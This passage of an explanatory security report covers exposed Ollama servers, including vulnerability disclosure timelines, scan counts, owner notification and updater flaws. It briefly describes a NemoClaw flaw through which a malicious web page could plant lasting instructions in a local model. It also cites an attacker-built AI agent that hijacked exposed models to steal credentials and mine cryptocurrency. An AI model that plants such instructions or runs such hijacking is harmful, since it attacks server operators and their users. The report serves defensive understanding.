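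The setting `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0` also opens an ordinary installation to other machines. Bertram (2026) writes in *Run Ollama on Windows Server Without Exposing Your LLMs* that this tends to happen when someone changes the setting so that a teammate can use the model. The change lets in everyone in the building if the machine is behind an office firewall, or everyone on the internet if it is a rented machine with a public address and no firewall. Ollama's own interface has no login, so anyone who connects can use the models, download new ones or delete existing ones.

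Other software can also expose Ollama. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (August 2026) reported that NVIDIA's NemoClaw exposed the interface of an Ollama copy on the same Windows machine. A malicious web page could then use the visitor's browser to plant lasting instructions in a model. NVIDIA fixed this as CVE-2026-65105, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Because the flaw was in NemoClaw, someone who followed only Ollama's releases could easily have missed it.

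### From a four-hour fix to months of silence

| | CVE-2024-37032 | CVE-2026-7482 | CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Takeover of the server | Leak of the server's memory | Malicious update on Windows |
| Report | 5 May 2024 | 2 February 2026 | 27 January 2026 |
| First reply | Same day | 25 February | None from the security address |
| Fixed release | 8 May 2024 (0.1.34) | 24 February (0.17.1) | None by 12 May |
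| CVE record or coordinator's notice | 31 May 2024 | 4 May | 29 April |
| Finder's article | 24 June 2024 | 2 May | By early May |
| Servers unpatched at publication | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Ollama wrote a fix for the 2024 flaw about four hours after Wiz reported it, and released the fix three days later. Wiz waited another 47 days to publish its article. When Wiz scanned the internet on 10 June, a month after the release, it still found "a large number" of vulnerable servers. Its figure of over 1,000 counts all the open servers it found, and it didn't publish how many of them were out of date.

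The official CVE record made the flaw harder to find automatically because MITRE lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a". Pentest-Tools' page *Ollama* dates the record to 31 May. The UAE's Cyber Security Council (2024) issued an alert the day after Wiz's article and 48 days after the fix.

By 2026 the maintainers were much slower to answer. Cyera found a flaw, which it named Bleeding Llama, that let a stranger copy parts of the server's memory, including other users' prompts and any access keys stored there. Cyera reported it on 2 February and asked again on the 13th. Its timeline dates Ollama's reply to 25 February, a day after the fixed version came out according to *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026). The timeline may be slightly off, since it also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that didn't exist.

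The release notes for 0.17.1 described new features and didn't mention security. Ollama asked Cyera's researcher to get a CVE number independently. The researcher suggested GitHub's advisory system as a faster route and warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent. The researcher eventually applied to MITRE, waited almost two months without a result, and then turned to Echo, a company that can assign CVE numbers. MITRE (2026) dates the published record to 4 May, 69 days after the fix.

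CERT/CC had meanwhile published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), dated 22 April, which describes what looks like the same flaw. The unchecked size in a model file, the step in which the data leaks and the way of sending it out all match. Jeremy Brown, who had used AI to look for flaws, found it. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, couldn't reach anyone and wrote that no patch was available. If the two flaws are the same, a patch had been out for 57 days when the note came out. An operator who trusted the note would sensibly have restricted model uploads, but would have had no reason to look for an update.

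The record for the second number, CVE-2026-5757, also has problems. MITRE lists the vendor as "Ollama AI" and 0.13.5 as the only affected version. CERT.hr (2026) shows that the record was published on 26 June, two months after the note, with a score of 7.5. Cyera's flaw scored higher, at 9.1 from Cyera itself and 8.8 in OpenCVE (2026), which also lists an EPSS score below 1% and no entry in CISA's catalog.

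The two Windows flaws went past the 90-day limit. Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security company Striga found that the Windows updater's signature check accepted any file. The updater also built the save path from the server's reply without checking it, so a malicious reply could place a program where Windows would run it at every login. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, messages to Ollama's security address went unanswered, and a maintainer contacted at a personal address sent one acknowledgement and then stopped replying.

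After five weeks, Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, took over. It published its notice on 29 April, 92 days after the report (CERT Polska, 2026). The notice listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and warned that other versions hadn't been tested. Striga checked the code of later releases and found the flaws unchanged up to 0.22.0, and Dmitruk said 0.23.0 had no patch either. A Windows user on 0.20 who read only the version range could have thought they were safe.

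Ollama added a fix to its main code on 11 May, 104 days after the report. The newest release at that point, 0.23.2, didn't include it. Later releases should, but CERT Polska's notice doesn't list a fixed version, and in August OSV still carried the statement that the maintainers hadn't supplied details. Windows users can look for the change, titled "app: harden update flows", in later release notes.

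Striga, Cyera and CERT/CC contacted Ollama within 13 days of each other, and two of them were probably reporting the same issue. A small team could lose track of reports that way, but this doesn't excuse the release notes, because the maintainers knew what they had fixed by the time they wrote the notes.

### How many servers are open

| Survey | Date | Ollama servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
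| Censys | Undated | 10,600 | Servers identified with high confidence |
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | Matches in the search engine FOFA |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days, apparently in 2025 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Method not given |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | 32,723 | Servers in a one-day snapshot |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in a scan of model lists |

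The sources are Censys' *Ollama Drama*, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) and, for Rapid7's scan, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Most of the difference between the totals comes from what each survey counted, so they don't show a rise to 300,000 followed by a collapse. SentinelOne and Censys saw 36% of their hosts exactly once, and most of the activity came from a core of about 23,000 hosts, a number much closer to the July snapshot. Home connections also change address from time to time, so one machine may appear in a long study as several hosts. Tens of thousands is a better estimate than hundreds of thousands for the number of servers a stranger could reach on a given day.

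Exposure of AI software in general seems to be growing. The increase reported in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) occurred over nine months. Ollama is by far the most common inference server in these counts. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 services that looked like vLLM and 4,234 that looked like llama.cpp, and Ibrahim and colleagues found 1,221 llama.cpp servers.

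The surveys also differ on where the hosts are. In SentinelOne's data, China had a little over 30% of the Ollama hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). Rapid7 found the most in Germany (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the US (1,097). The US ranked first in the count by Hou and colleagues, but that count combined 15 kinds of AI software. A national team can't tell from these rankings what share of the Ollama hosts is in its own country.

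Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to a sample of 384 open Ollama servers, and 80% responded to at least one. About 57% responded to a request to generate text. Censys got a model response from only 1,500 of the 10,600 servers it found, or 14%, perhaps because many had no model ready. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN found a login page or similar check on 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services. Services behind a login are harder to recognise from outside, so the true share with protection is probably higher.

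Rapid7 found traces of outsiders in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). The traces included oddly named marker models and models downloaded from a bare internet address. Someone who only sends prompts leaves nothing in the list, so the real share could be higher. An unfamiliar name in the list may be the first warning some operators get. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

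### What the scans miss, and why nobody knows the patch lag

Scans count some things that aren't real servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name on two IP addresses, and took this as a sign of ready-made hosting setups. Decoys, or web servers that give the same reply on every port, seem at least as likely an explanation. Only 10 of the 362 supposed vLLM services they sampled responded to their requests; the rest may have been well protected or misidentified.

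Scans also miss real servers. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys found were on a port other than the usual one, so a scan of only the usual port would miss them. A proxy can hide the program behind it. An office server that every employee can reach doesn't appear if the firewall blocks outsiders. The newer address system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to search completely. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one open Ollama server among the devices it examined, which were mostly routers, and warns against concluding that exposure is negligible elsewhere.

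None of these surveys gives the share of servers running an outdated version. In the sample by Hou and colleagues, only nine of the 384 servers returned their version number when queried. That is surprisingly few for servers that did list their models, so the test may have been faulty. Version numbers can also mislead, because a decoy can report any number and a distribution can patch an old version without changing its number.

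Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long Ollama servers take to get patched. SentinelOne and Censys used the right method, repeated scans, but they published no version data and apparently finished before the 2026 flaws became known. A useful study would record each server's version before a security release and check it every few days afterwards. It would also have to account for servers that disappear, which may have been patched and closed, switched off, or given a new address. For now, Wiz's report of a "large number" of unpatched servers after a month is about the only direct evidence.

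### Contacting the owner of the network

Someone who finds an open server usually knows only its internet address. The Shadowserver Foundation and national teams can pass the address to the network's owner. For a home connection, the owner is the internet provider, which knows the customer. But SentinelOne couldn't determine the type of network for 19% of the hosts, and it argues that security teams often have no way to influence machines in homes or with small hosting companies.

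No study appears to have measured how Ollama operators respond to such messages. In the 2014 Heartbleed study, e-mails raised the share of owners who patched by about 13 percentage points. If a campaign covered all 32,723 servers in the July snapshot and had the same effect, about 4,250 more operators would act. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li et al., 2016) reports that messages about several kinds of security problem had an effect, but most recipients did nothing, and reminders didn't help.

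Those two studies dealt largely with people who manage networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) tested notifications on ordinary customers of an internet provider, which is closer to Ollama's case. Their devices were infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers. E-mail alone had no measurable effect. When the provider restricted the connection to a page explaining the problem, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Without any notice, 58% to 74% also disappeared, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. An open Ollama port survives a restart, so fewer of these ports would close by themselves.

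So internet providers can cut customers off, though that is harsh on someone who has only left a port open, perhaps on purpose. Signs of strangers on the server, like those Rapid7 found, would be a fairer reason. Cloud companies could take the milder step of blocking Ollama's usual port on new machines until the customer asks for it to be opened. That would miss servers on other ports, but it would protect people who would otherwise open theirs without realising it.

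### Safer defaults and notices in the program

Ollama could refuse to listen on a network unless the operator sets a password or explicitly declines one. Ray is making this change after years of attacks. Requiring this choice would annoy people who share a server on a trusted network, and it wouldn't protect servers that never get the update.

Hou and colleagues' sample suggests that default settings matter a great deal. Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, responded to requests without a login on two of 381 servers (0.5%), compared with 80% for Ollama. Part of the gap may come from how the two programs are built, but people who install Open WebUI get a login requirement without having to know anything about security. That requirement doesn't help if Ollama's own port is also open.

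A notice inside the program would reach operators who don't subscribe to any alerts. Ollama's Windows program already contacts the company to check for updates, and according to Hartmann it keeps checking even when the user has turned off downloads. It could show a line such as "this update fixes a serious security flaw". Ollama would have to write that line, and it didn't mention the security fix in the release notes for 0.17.1. A server without a screen would need the notice in its log or in the reply to a command, where fewer people would see it.

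### The trouble with automatic updates

Automatic updates don't depend on anyone reading a warning. A Windows user who had them on could have received the fix for Bleeding Llama in February, without a CVE number and without learning that the flaw existed. If automatic updates cut the time it takes to patch half the servers from 30 days to 3, as in the LMDeploy calculation, almost none would remain vulnerable after a month.

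The desktop program's updater mostly doesn't reach operators of open servers, because that program normally accepts connections only from its own machine. On Linux, operators update by running the installer again. The container image, unlike the desktop program, listens on every network interface, and a container keeps its old version until somebody replaces it.

The flaws Striga reported show the danger of a badly made updater. Ollama's updater downloaded and ran files without asking, so anyone who controlled the reply to its update check could run code on the machine. This is probably harder to do on hotel or conference Wi-Fi than Hartmann suggests, because the connection is encrypted and Dmitruk's account of interception involves a forged certificate. An attacker who broke into Ollama's update servers would not need a forged certificate and could reach every Windows user with automatic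 updates on.

The fix makes the Windows program accept only files that carry Ollama's signature, as the Mac version already did. An attacker would then have to steal the signing key or get malicious code into a genuine release. Releasing updates to a small share of users first would limit the damage from such an attack, but it would delay urgent fixes for everyone else. Teams that share a server may prefer to choose when it updates, since an update interrupts everyone using the model.

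Until the fix was released, Dmitruk and Hartmann both advised Windows users to turn off automatic downloads. That was reasonable advice for a laptop whose server accepts no outside connections, because attackers couldn't exploit Bleeding Llama on it over the network. But users who followed the advice won't receive the fixed updater automatically. They have to find out that it exists, install it by hand and remember to turn downloads back on.
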